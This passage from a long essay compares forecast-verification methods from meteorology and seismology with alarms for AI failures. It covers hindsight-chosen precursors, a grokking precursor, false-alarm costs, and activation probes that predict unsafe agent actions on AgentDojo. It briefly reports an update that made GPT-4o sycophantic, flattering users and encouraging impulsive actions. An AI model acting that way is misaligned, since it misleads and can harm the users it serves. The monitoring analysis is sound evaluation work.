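| 0.01% | 16% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.67 |

The same number of random alarms would detect 10% of failures in the first row and 0.01% in the last. The monitor detects about 6 times as many failures as random alarms in the first row and about 1,600 times as many in the last, while the two older scores fall steeply. EDI is steadier, but it is little help in deciding whether to act on an alarm. In the last row, the monitor misses 84% of failures, and 84% of its alarms are false.

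EDI can also mislead when the number of alarms is far from the number of failures. If a monitor flags every failure, log *D* is zero and EDI equals 1, whether the false-alarm rate is 5% or 50%. Ferro and Stephenson therefore recommend first adjusting the threshold until alarms and failures are equally common, and reporting separately how far the original threshold was from that point. The adjustment matters for AI monitors with a fixed false-alarm budget. At a budget of 5% and a base rate of 0.2%, a monitor that catches every failure raises about 26 alarms per failure, so its EDI at that threshold would be meaningless.

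Weather services are still testing how widely the index applies. *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* (Odak, Perić and Lozuk, 2026) compared scores for strong and weak winds at Croatia's weather service. The researchers found that EDI gave consistent assessments of both frequent and rare events, but had some of the same limitations as other yes-or-no scores.

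## Choosing the signal after the event

By the binomial test, a monitor whose alarms cover 30% of the time has a 4.7% chance of catching six or more of ten failures by luck. That figure is valid only if someone chose every detail of the monitor before looking at the failures. Many claimed precursors are instead found after a system fails, when people go back through its records to see what they missed.

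### How a search creates a precursor

Suppose a company's AI service breaks down on day 100. The company has logged 50 daily measurements, such as error counts and response lengths. None of them has any connection with the breakdown or with the others, and none drifts up or down over time. An engineer can still find a precursor:

1. She starts from the breakdown and works backwards.
2. She searches the 50 records for one that reached its highest value in the last five days. Each has a 5% chance of doing so, so she has a 1 − 0.95^50 = 92% chance of finding at least one.
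3. She sets the threshold just below that peak, so the alarm never sounds earlier and there are no false alarms.
4. She adjusts the window. If the most striking record peaked eight days before the breakdown, she allows ten days instead of five.
5. She adjusts the onset. If the record peaked the day after the service began to fail, she dates the breakdown from the first customer complaint.
6. She publishes if she has found something. Otherwise she returns to her other work, and nobody hears about the search.

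Her report would describe a signal that came days before the breakdown, with no false alarms in 100 days. Every figure in the report could be correct, but the signal would not help the company predict the next breakdown.

The choices multiply quickly. Five signals, two thresholds and two windows make 20 settings. If each has a 4.7% chance of a lucky result and the settings are independent, the chance that the best of them looks significant is

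1 − (1 − 0.047)^20 = 62%

Settings tried on the same data usually overlap, so the true chance tends to be lower than 62%, though still well above 4.7%. VAN's rules have six or more adjustable settings, and just two options for each would give at least 64 combinations.

A researcher can correct for the search by dividing the 5% standard by the number of settings she tried, which gives 0.25% for 20 settings. At 30% coverage, a monitor would then need eight hits out of ten instead of six. But the correction works only if she counts every setting she considered, including those she rejected after a glance at a graph. It also can't account for other people's searches. If 20 teams each test one worthless signal, about one will get a result at the 4.7% level, and that team is the most likely to publish.

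Combining signals makes the problem worse. Gertsik and colleagues point out that the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of earthquakes. Five precursors with four levels each can combine in 4^5 = 1,024 ways, and most of these combinations will have no earthquake in the record. A combination that happens to have two or three earthquakes will look like a discovery. They present a theorem by their co-author Krichevets that selecting arbitrary features from a learning sample is useless in principle. They want researchers to start from precursors that physical theory already explains.

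That is too strict for AI monitors if taken literally. De Negri and colleagues' probes learned from examples, without a theory of repetition loops, and still gave early warnings on new responses. A developer can test a signal on thousands of new responses and quickly discard one that worked only by chance. Seismologists may wait decades for the next large earthquake in a region, so they depend more on theory to limit the search.

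### Why failures alone are not enough

A researcher who studies only failures can fill in just half of the two-by-two table. She can calculate the detection rate, but without healthy cases she can't calculate the false-alarm rate or the false-alarm ratio. If Finley had recorded only the occasions with tornadoes, he could not have counted his 72 false alarms.

The healthy days before a failure are a partial substitute only if the researcher hasn't already used them to set the threshold. The engineer had no false alarms in 100 days because she chose a threshold that guaranteed none. The magnetic signal before the Loma Prieta earthquake also drew attention only because an earthquake followed it.

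### Critical slowing down

For some sudden changes, a theory does say in advance what the precursor should look like. A lake or a forest in a stable state recovers from small disturbances. As it approaches a tipping point, beyond which it shifts to a different state, the forces that restore it weaken and each recovery takes longer. Scientists call this critical slowing down. In a simple model, where *x* is the distance from the stable state,

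next *x* = *a* × current *x* + a random push

The autocorrelation, *a*, measures how closely each reading resembles the last. The system loses half of a disturbance in one step at *a* = 0.5, but takes about seven steps to do so at *a* = 0.9. Pushes also accumulate when recovery is slow. The variance of *x* is the variance of the pushes divided by 1 − *a*², which makes it 1.3 times as large at *a* = 0.5 and 5.3 times as large at *a* = 0.9. Autocorrelation and variance should therefore both rise as a system approaches a tipping point.

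Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on abrupt change in climate, ecosystems and society, sets several conditions for using these signals. Most importantly, researchers need independent evidence that the system has a tipping point, because a system can recover more slowly without being about to tip. They should also check that the trend survives different window lengths and different ways of removing the long-term drift. Even a real trend usually doesn't show how far away the tipping point is. Changes in instruments can also mislead researchers. A newer satellite sensor with less noise raises the measured autocorrelation but lowers the variance, so researchers should be suspicious when the two move in opposite directions.

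The theory covers systems that are being slowly pushed towards a tipping point. A stable system can also collapse by chance, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that such collapses can produce the same signals. They named the mistake of overlooking this after a courtroom error. In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned a conviction based on a calculation that a random person had less than a one-in-12-million chance of matching the culprit's description. Even if few innocent people match, a person who matches may well be innocent, since a large population can contain several matches. Similarly, a stable system rarely collapses by chance, but most of the collapses someone finds by searching historical records may have happened that way.

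Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept the birth and death rules constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. For each collapse, they took the record up to just before it happened and calculated the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window half as long as the record. They then measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of points and runs from −1 (always falling) to 1 (always rising). The collapsed populations were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than the simulated populations as a whole, although all followed the same rules.

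This happens because a stable population that drifts towards the threshold is normally pulled back. It crosses only through a rapid series of losses, during which successive readings resemble one another and lie far from the average. The record ends at the collapse, so these readings always fall in the last windows, where they look like a rising trend.

At the time of the forecast, these populations were still more likely to recover than to collapse, so the signals shouldn't count as successes even though a collapse followed. Many other populations drifted just as far and recovered, but a study of collapses leaves them out. Ending the record before the last drift doesn't solve the problem, because researchers rarely know when that drift began, and an earlier cut could also remove the signal from systems that really were approaching a tipping point.

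Boettiger and Hastings did better with a more specific method. They fitted a model in which one number describes movement towards a tipping point, and that number didn't differ from zero for any of the 266 populations. They caution that the bias can still affect this method. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that purely random collapses may never be detectable in advance.

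Repeated experiments avoid the bias because the researcher keeps every case, whether or not it collapsed. Ecologists rely on historical cases because they can seldom repeat the collapse of a lake or a coral reef, but AI developers can repeat a small training run many times.

### A claimed warning of grokking

Small training runs sometimes show a change called grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then long afterwards abruptly starts to get the new ones right. Grokking is welcome, not a failure, but a method for predicting it needs the same checks as a method for predicting failure. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a precursor called the commutator defect.

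To compute it, Xu takes two small batches of training examples, A and B. One copy of the network learns from A and then B, and another from B and then A. The defect is

distance between the two resulting networks / (size of the update from A × size of the update from B)

If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. A large defect means the slope changes sharply nearby, so it reflects the curvature of the loss. The alarm sounds when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

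One of Xu's tasks was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs, 12 grokked. The alarm sounded before grokking in 11 of those, by between 800 and 112,000 training steps, and never sounded in the other. On a second task, working out how deeply brackets are nested, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and Xu's table shows the alarm sounding before grokking in all 15.

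Xu also ran six controls without weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small and encourages grokking, and none grokked. Experiments that changed the training directly are better evidence that the defect matters. On the bracket task, a single push that increased the defect brought grokking forward from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. Removing the parts of each update outside the main directions of learning delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks.

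Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. With added noise, the model grokked SCAN in about 8,500 steps, compared with about 9,500 for the fastest untouched run, a gain of 11% rather than the 32% Xu reports. With a larger push, it did not grok within the time allowed. Xu's earlier *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) found that increasing the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic, a third task. Fully restricting the updates prevented grokking there, but so did an equally severe restriction to random directions. The partial restrictions are more convincing because they delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while random ones delayed it by less than 50.

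#### The power law

Xu's most striking claim is that lead time follows a power law. For SCAN the formula is

lead time = 0.149 × (step of grokking)^1.18

with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Xu emphasises that the exponent is above 1, which means that slower runs get proportionally more warning.

But lead time is the step of grokking minus the step of the alarm, so the step of grokking is on both sides of the formula. When alarms come early, lead time is nearly equal to total time, so the two are bound to fit closely. An alarm that measured nothing and sounded at step 1,000 of every SCAN run would have come before grokking in all 12 runs. For the 11 runs in Xu's fit, that alarm's lead times give an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.98. Any alarm at a fixed step *c* produces an exponent above 1, because the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is *t* / (*t* − *c*) at total time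 *t*.

The formula also can't hold for long runs. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, so the alarm would have had to sound before training began.

The individual runs don't support Xu's suggestion that an operator who sees an alarm can expect grokking "within a predictable window". In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm sounded at step 1,500 both times, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The formula gives two answers for an alarm at that step, roughly 4,700 and 29,000.

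The lead times also depend heavily on the definition of grokking. Xu's main results use the point at which accuracy on new examples has been at least 98% for three checks in a row. A later section of the same paper uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%. For the same learning rates and seeds, with the alarms at the same steps, the mean lead times are:

| Task (three runs each) | To first reaching 95% | To three checks in a row at 98% |
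|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 2,033 steps | 5,767 steps |
| Brackets | 800 steps | 4,733 steps |

Xu has a good reason for the stricter definition, since accuracy in some bracket runs crossed the 98% line more than 80 times. In one of these runs, accuracy first reached 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but didn't stay there until step 11,900, so the lead time is zero under the looser definition and 11,000 steps under the stricter one.

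#### Alarms without grokking

The false-alarm rate depends on how many of the six controls set off the alarm. Xu describes the controls as producing "no false positives", but this means only that none of them grokked.

The earlier paper suggests that many would. Two arithmetic operations in it never grokked, yet their defect reached 30 to 50 times its starting level, well past the tenfold rise in the alarm rule. Operations that normally grok showed a comparable rise when trained without weight decay, but did not grok. Xu concludes there that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

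Raising the threshold to 100 would remove these false alarms, because the defect rose at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold on the two operations that didn't. But Xu found that the two groups overlap early in training and can be told apart only in retrospect. The higher threshold would also reduce the lead time, and nobody has reported how much would be left.

The alarm also misses more cases than the SCAN results suggest. In the earlier paper, Xu trained models on six operations at six learning rates, with three seeds each. Four of the operations grok, which gives 72 runs, but the power law for arithmetic uses only the 43 (about 60%) with a detectable onset. Most of the missing runs probably had fast learning rates, at which the defect rises much less. A power law fitted on logarithmic axes also can't include alarms that come after grokking, because their lead times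 are negative and have no logarithm.

Experiments with partial restrictions suggest that the defect may well play a part in grokking. But a necessary condition makes a poor alarm if it is also present in many runs that never grok. The missing test would be to fix the alarm rule, run many networks that do and don't grok, and compare the alarm with one that always sounds at step 1,000. This would take little computing time, since Xu estimates that all the SCAN and bracket experiments take about 24 hours on one Apple computer.

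### Rating a conversation after it has failed

A similar problem arises when people ask where a failed conversation went wrong. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied five sets of records: customer support, appointment booking, requests for charity donations, agents doing computer tasks, and agents doing simulated household tasks. They gave 100 failures from each set to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had access to the whole record and the fact that it had ended in failure, and rated every turn from 1 (no contribution to the failure) to 5 (critical).

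The judges gave an average rating of 4 or more to only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns, depending on the set. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. One of the researchers rated 50 of the failures without seeing the judges' scores and found the same general pattern. The correlation with the judges' ratings was moderate to strong, at 0.49 to 0.74.

The figures depend on how the ratings are combined. For appointment booking, averaging the three judges' ratings puts 5.4% of turns in the high group, and the first of these comes 84% of the way through. If a turn instead counts as high when at least two judges rated it 4 or more, 10.4% of turns are high and the first comes 75% of the way through.

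These ratings show where a reader who knows the ending sees the trouble. The judges rated only failures, so the ratings don't show how often similar turns occur in conversations that end well. An "access denied" error looks important in the record of an agent that never recovers, but many successful agents may get the same error and find a way round it. The ratings also don't show that a reader who didn't know the ending would have noticed the turn. Baidya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings measure neither causes nor how well a turn predicts failure.

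The ratings also don't prove that early warning is impossible. A judge may find nothing wrong with a customer's opening request, even if requests of that kind usually fail. A monitor trained on thousands of outcomes could learn which requests usually fail and give a warning at the first turn.

Baidya and colleagues also tested the three models as monitors, which shows how much harder the task is without knowing the ending. At each turn, the models read only the conversation so far and estimated the chance of failure, in successful conversations as well as failed ones. On appointment booking, the best model reached 73% accuracy, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would reach about 67%, because that share of the conversations succeed. On household tasks, where the share of successes is similar, the best model reached 97%. The hindsight ratings gave little indication of this difference,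 because judges had found few important turns in both sets, with the first ones fairly late.

### The testers who felt something was off

Companies also look back for missed warnings after a bad release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that its automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

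OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Looking back, it wrote that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and user trials override those impressions.

The testers did speak up before the release, but the meaning of their warning became clear only later. They hadn't named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. To judge how useful such a warning is, we would need to know how often testers say the same about releases that turn out to be harmless.

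OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it doesn't report what testers said about any except the April one. If they had felt that something was off each time, their remark about the April one would carry no information. If they had objected only to the April update, and it was the only bad one of the five, that would be encouraging, but a single objection placed at random would have a one-in-five chance of picking it.

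OpenAI has since promised to block releases on the basis of such impressions even when the measurements look good. That may be sensible, because delaying an update for a closer look can do little harm compared with releasing a harmful one, but this one case can't show how many harmless updates the policy would delay. The account more clearly supports testing for known risks. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company could have added such a test without knowing how reliable its testers' impressions were.

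### Using hindsight to find ideas

It is still reasonable to study past failures. When failures are rare, old records may be the only place to look for a signal, and an investigator who waited for a complete theory before looking would miss most of what there is to learn. A threshold chosen in hindsight can be a good one, but the evidence for it has to come from cases that weren't used to choose it, including systems that didn't fail.

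Baidya and colleagues used their ratings in this way. Their finding that important turns are few and often late led them to design a monitor that learns from final outcomes which turns to weight most heavily. They didn't train it on the judges' ratings. They then compared it with a simpler monitor on separate conversations, both successful and failed, giving each monitor only the conversation so far. The best accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on customer support and from 69% to 80% on appointment booking. On the other three sets it rose by only two or three percentage points. The donation-request set had just 102 test conversations, so a gain of that size there could easily be luck.

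## What false alarms cost

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. An operator can put up with many false alarms if each one leads to a two-minute look at an AI agent's log, but even a few may be too many if each one leads to cancelling the agent's work and paying a specialist to do it by hand. A false-alarm limit of 5% or 10% is therefore arbitrary until someone compares the losses from responding with the losses from the failure.

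### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have made this comparison with a simple model since at least 1922. Protection costs *C* whether or not the bad event happens, and it prevents a loss of *L* if the event does happen. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the rule for when to act. If the event has probability *p*, acting costs *C*, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *pL*, which means when

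*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a failed agent run costs a company $1,000. A $20 review that would catch the mistake is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 2%, but having a specialist redo the task for $400 is worthwhile only above 40%. The agent monitor in the earlier example flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of healthy ones, and 5% of runs fail. About 30% of its alarms are therefore correct, which is enough to justify the review but not the specialist.

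Published cost-loss ratios for weather decisions tend to be low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a ratio of 0.03, a raisin grower should act on a warning even if 96% of such warnings are false.

The rule assumes that the response prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the probability has to be twice as high to justify responding, and if the alarm comes too late to prevent anything, no probability justifies it. The rule also minimises average expense, so a company that could not survive the loss should act at a lower probability.

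To use the rule, an operator needs a probability, and a monitor's score may not be one. If a monitor gives a run a score of 0.3, the operator has to check how often runs with similar scores went on to fail. She should keep lowering the threshold as long as the *extra* alarms are right more often than *C*/*L*. Suppose *C*/*L* is 2% and a lower threshold would add 100 alarms, only one of them right. The change is not worth making, even if 20% of all alarms would still be right.

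### The same warning for different users

Richardson measures what a warning is worth to a particular user by comparing three expenses. Without the warning, the user would choose the cheaper of always acting and never acting. With a perfect warning, she would act only when a failure was coming. The relative value of a real warning is

(expense without the warning − expense with it) / (expense without the warning − expense with a perfect one)

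A perfect warning scores 1, and a warning that saves nothing scores 0. If the score is below 0, ECMWF, the European weather centre, advises users to ignore the forecast and decide by the base rate.

The following table applies this to 1,000 runs watched by the agent monitor above. Fifty runs fail, and each failure costs $1,000. The monitor raises 135 alarms, 40 correct and 95 false, and misses ten failures.

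| Response | *C*/*L* | Never act | Always act | Act on alarms | Perfect warning | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the files, $1 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $10,135 | $50 | −9.6 |
| Quick review, $20 | 2% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $12,700 | $1,000 | 0.38 |
| Thorough review, $50 | 5% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $16,750 | $2,500 | 0.70 |
| Specialist redoes the task, $400 | 40% | $50,000 | $400,000 | $64,000 | $20,000 | −0.47 |

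The monitor is worth having only if the company responds to its alarms with one of the two reviews. The company should back up every run, because backups are cheap and waiting for an alarm would leave the ten missed failures unprotected. The specialist is so expensive that the company should accept the failures instead.

The monitor has positive value only for cost-loss ratios between 1.2% and 30%. The lower limit is the chance of failure when the monitor is silent (10 / 865), and the upper limit is the chance that an alarm is right (40 / 135). The value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Peirce's score. Finley's tornado forecasts had a Peirce score of 0.52, so they were worth 52% as much as perfect forecasts to someone with a ratio of 1.8%, the base rate of tornadoes, and nothing to anyone with a ratio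 above 28%.

Real weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined ECMWF's five-day-ahead forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day during the winter of 2001–02. Users with a ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those above 0.6 or below 0.2 got none.

More users benefit if a forecast includes a probability and each user can choose how high it must be before they act. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, shows this with forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 got 40% of the value of perfect forecasts by acting whenever the probability was at least 10%, but got no value by waiting for a probability above 50%. A company that sells one monitor to many customers should let them set their own thresholds, since a fixed budget such as PrefixGuard's 10% will suit only some of them.

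A single skill score can't show how much a forecast's value varies between users. For forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, the Brier skill score was 0.06 and another common score, based on AUROC, was 0.65. The Brier skill score equals the overall value for users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios, while the AUROC-based score is close to the value for the best-placed user, about 0.6. A high AUROC therefore indicates how much the best-placed user could gain from a monitor, but a particular operator may gain much less.

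### Whether false alarms wear out trust

These calculations assume that people respond to every alarm. Forecasters have long worried that people who have heard many false alarms will stop taking shelter. Researchers have closely studied whether this happens with tornado warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used records of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes killed more people where earlier local warnings had more often been false, allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and the lead time. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The result held for several definitions of the local area and period. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size, which suggests that the National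 Weather Service could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings.

Casualty records don't show who took shelter, however, so this evidence is indirect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that a forecaster named Spann has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false at the time, but that is close to the national average of about 75%, so the false alarm ratio alone can't explain why a particular city suffered more than others.

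For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. They estimated that each additional ten percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

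Yet the respondents didn't seem to know how often their local warnings were false. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. After the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict these ratings, and the ratings did not predict what people did. False alarms might still change people's habits even if people don't keep count. But everyone in a county shares the same ratio, so the study effectively compares 17 places. Its model also left out the strength of the tornado, although the events ranged from false alarms to tornadoes in the second-highest category. The response rate was only 11%.

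*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a 2016 online survey of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. Respondents thought on average that 39% of local warnings were false, when the actual share was about 87%, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual share. The actual share also did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past warning. Taken at face value, the margins of error in the two analyses rule out a fall of more than about 6% in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the share of false warnings, compared with Trainor and colleagues' 18%, so a small sample alone does not explain the result.

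People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. But these stated intentions are weak evidence of how people will act in a storm.

The studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things, from deaths to actions that people remembered. County ratios are also unreliable. The average county in Lim and colleagues' data had about 13 warnings in five years, so luck alone would typically move its ratio by nearly ten percentage points, making any real effect harder to detect. Trainor and colleagues averaged over only three years, so their ratios were probably no more reliable.

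Residents and forecasters may also disagree about which warnings were false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described one issued without good cause. Someone who watches a dangerous storm pass a few miles away may not consider the warning a mistake. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning, but that this may not hold when false alarms are repeated.

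Results are also mixed in the other research that Lim and colleagues review. In one survey, false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service and people's stated willingness to respond. In an experiment with winter-weather warnings, reducing the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. The casualty study is still a good reason to take the effect seriously because it measures deaths and injuries directly, but the surveys have not established how false alarms would cause them.

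### When operators respond to only some alarms

None of these studies involved people who watch AI systems. An engineer who investigates twenty alarms a day soon learns how many are false, whereas a resident of the south-eastern US gets two or three tornado warnings a year and may never learn whether a tornado formed. The engineer's situation is more like a 1995 laboratory experiment, cited by Lim and colleagues, in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the alarms were to be true.

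At the company in the table, about 30% of the monitor's alarms are correct, so engineers with this habit would carry out the $20 review for only about 30% of alarms. The total cost would rise from $12,700 to about $38,900, nearly twice the cost of reviewing every run.

A stricter threshold could then be better. Suppose it detects 60% of failing runs and flags 2% of healthy ones. If the engineers reviewed every alarm, it would cost about $21,000, more than the original threshold would. But 61% of its alarms would be right, so engineers who respond in proportion would review 61% of them, and the total would be about $32,200, compared with $38,900 for the original threshold. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the cost-loss model by letting compliance depend on the false-alarm rate, so the best threshold is no longer simply *C*/*L*.

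In this example, the company would still do better to review every run or to make the engineers review every alarm. It could also show the engineers the probability of failure with each alarm. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites earlier studies in which people made better decisions when given probabilities, though they improved less than they could have.

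### How false alarms add up in agents

A monitor that checks an agent repeatedly has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how quickly they add up. If each check has a false-alarm rate *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks of a healthy task is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-check task, the operator would have to reduce the rate per check to about 0.5%.

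Checks of the same task are often related, which can make the false-alarm rate for the whole task lower or higher. With ten checks, that rate stays at 5% if the same harmless feature of a task sets off all of them or none, and rises to 50% if no two ever give a false alarm on the same task. An operator therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole tasks, as Huang and colleagues did for PrefixGuard.

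#### How many healthy cases a budget needs

Even a correctly defined false-alarm rate is uncertain if the operator has few healthy cases. Suppose she sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent healthy cases. The true rate exceeds 5% only if none of those cases came from the highest-scoring 5% of all healthy cases. The chance of that is 0.95^*m*, which first drops below 5% at *m* = 59, so she needs at least 59 healthy cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%.

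A 10% budget needs at least 29 cases by the same calculation, and a 1% budget needs at least 299. With only the minimum number of cases, the operator must use the strictest threshold her data allow. With 100 cases, she can use the second-highest score for a 5% budget or the fifth-highest for a 10% budget. Meeting the budget doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect any failures.

One of Gao's tests, on a benchmark of web tasks, had only 23 independent healthy cases for setting the threshold. With so few cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is zero, but Gao rightly doesn't count this as a success.

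#### Results on AgentDojo

Gao also tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The monitors used the agent model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether the agent would go on to take an unsafe action. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Alarms counted as detections on unsafe attempts and as false alarms on safe ones, so one case could produce both.

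One monitor averaged the activations over the agent's whole input. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at its 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A few safe attempts with very high scores can push a strict threshold above the score of every unsafe attempt, yet they barely lower AUROC, which compares every unsafe attempt with every safe one. Taking the highest score from several attempts at each task makes such outliers more likely.

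A second monitor, which read only the activations at the end of the input, had the opposite problem. At its 10% setting, it caught 20 of the 38 unsafe cases but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. Gao had set the threshold on 100 other healthy cases. If the test cases had been like those, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different tasks, and a threshold's guarantee holds only for cases like those used to set it.

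An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between kinds of task. A third monitor, which used only information visible in the agent's record, had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% at the 5% setting. Both of its false alarms came from tasks involving the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14%.

Activation monitors may still be useful despite these results. AgentDojo supplied fewer than the 40 unsafe cases Gao had set as a minimum, and an agent that gets one attempt per task would need a different test. Gao's monitors did better at recognising high-stakes requests (AUROC 0.96) and predicting when a model would refuse to answer (AUROC 0.93). At the 5% setting, they detected 64% and 72% of cases respectively, with actual false-alarm rates below 3%.

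In another experiment on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The method is not reliable, because a similar attempt at the 5% setting failed, but the first result shows that a monitor with a lower AUROC can be the better alarm.

### Stopping training runs early

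Gao did not measure the losses from the false alarms. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tests whether language models and other methods can predict the course of a training run. In the failure-detection test of its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, a correct alarm saves computing time on a doomed run and a false alarm stops a healthy one, so the saving and the loss can both be expressed as shares of a run's planned training budget.

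The test used 100 runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and 200 similar runs that did not fail. Each monitor read the training record at up to four points and could stop the run once. Zhao and colleagues used runs from other sources to set the thresholds, allowing false alarms on 20% of healthy runs.

The best monitor applied boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to statistics of the training curves. It caught 41% of the failing runs, about twice what random alarms at that rate could achieve. In those runs, the median lead time from alarm to failure was 60% of the training budget. The monitor saved an average of 20% of the budget across all failing runs, including those it missed.

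But it also stopped 20.5% of the healthy runs, usually early, which cut off an average of 17% of the budget across all healthy runs. It raised 41 correct alarms and 41 false ones. A correct alarm saved an average of 49% of a run's budget, while a false one cut off 83%. Over the whole test, it saved the equivalent of 20 full training runs and cut off the equivalent of 34 from healthy runs.

If a unit of healthy training lost is as bad as a unit of doomed training saved is good, the monitor breaks even when

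0.20 × share of runs that fail = 0.17 × share that do not

This requires 46% of runs to fail. One-third of the runs in the test failed, but Zhao and colleagues chose that share, and a company's own share could be much lower. The other monitors need at least as many failures to break even:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Budget saved per failing run | Budget cut off per healthy run | Share of runs that must fail to break even |
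|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 41% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 7% | 15% | 68% |
| Simple statistical model, failure in the next 10% | 35% | 9% | 8% | 47% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 11% | 16% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 7% | 16% | 70% |
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 4% | 12% | 75% |

One rule caught 51% of failures, but the table leaves it out because it uses the same statistic that defines 38 of the failures. The simple statistical model catches fewer failures than the trees, and its median lead time is only 10% of the budget. It still breaks even at almost the same point because it stops healthy runs later, so each false alarm cuts off less training. An earlier alarm saves more when it is right, but it also cuts off more useful training when it is wrong.

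These break-even points depend on what the team does after an alarm. If it discovers its mistake and restarts a healthy run from the beginning, it wastes only the training done before the alarm. For the boosted trees, that is roughly 3.5% of the budget per healthy run, so the monitor would break even if about 15% of runs failed. If the team pauses the run, inspects it and resumes from a saved checkpoint, a false alarm causes little more than an inspection and a delay. If a false alarm leads the team to abandon an experiment whose result is worth far more than the computing time, the monitor would not be justified even if 46% of runs failed.

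## Warnings of rare or unprecedented failures

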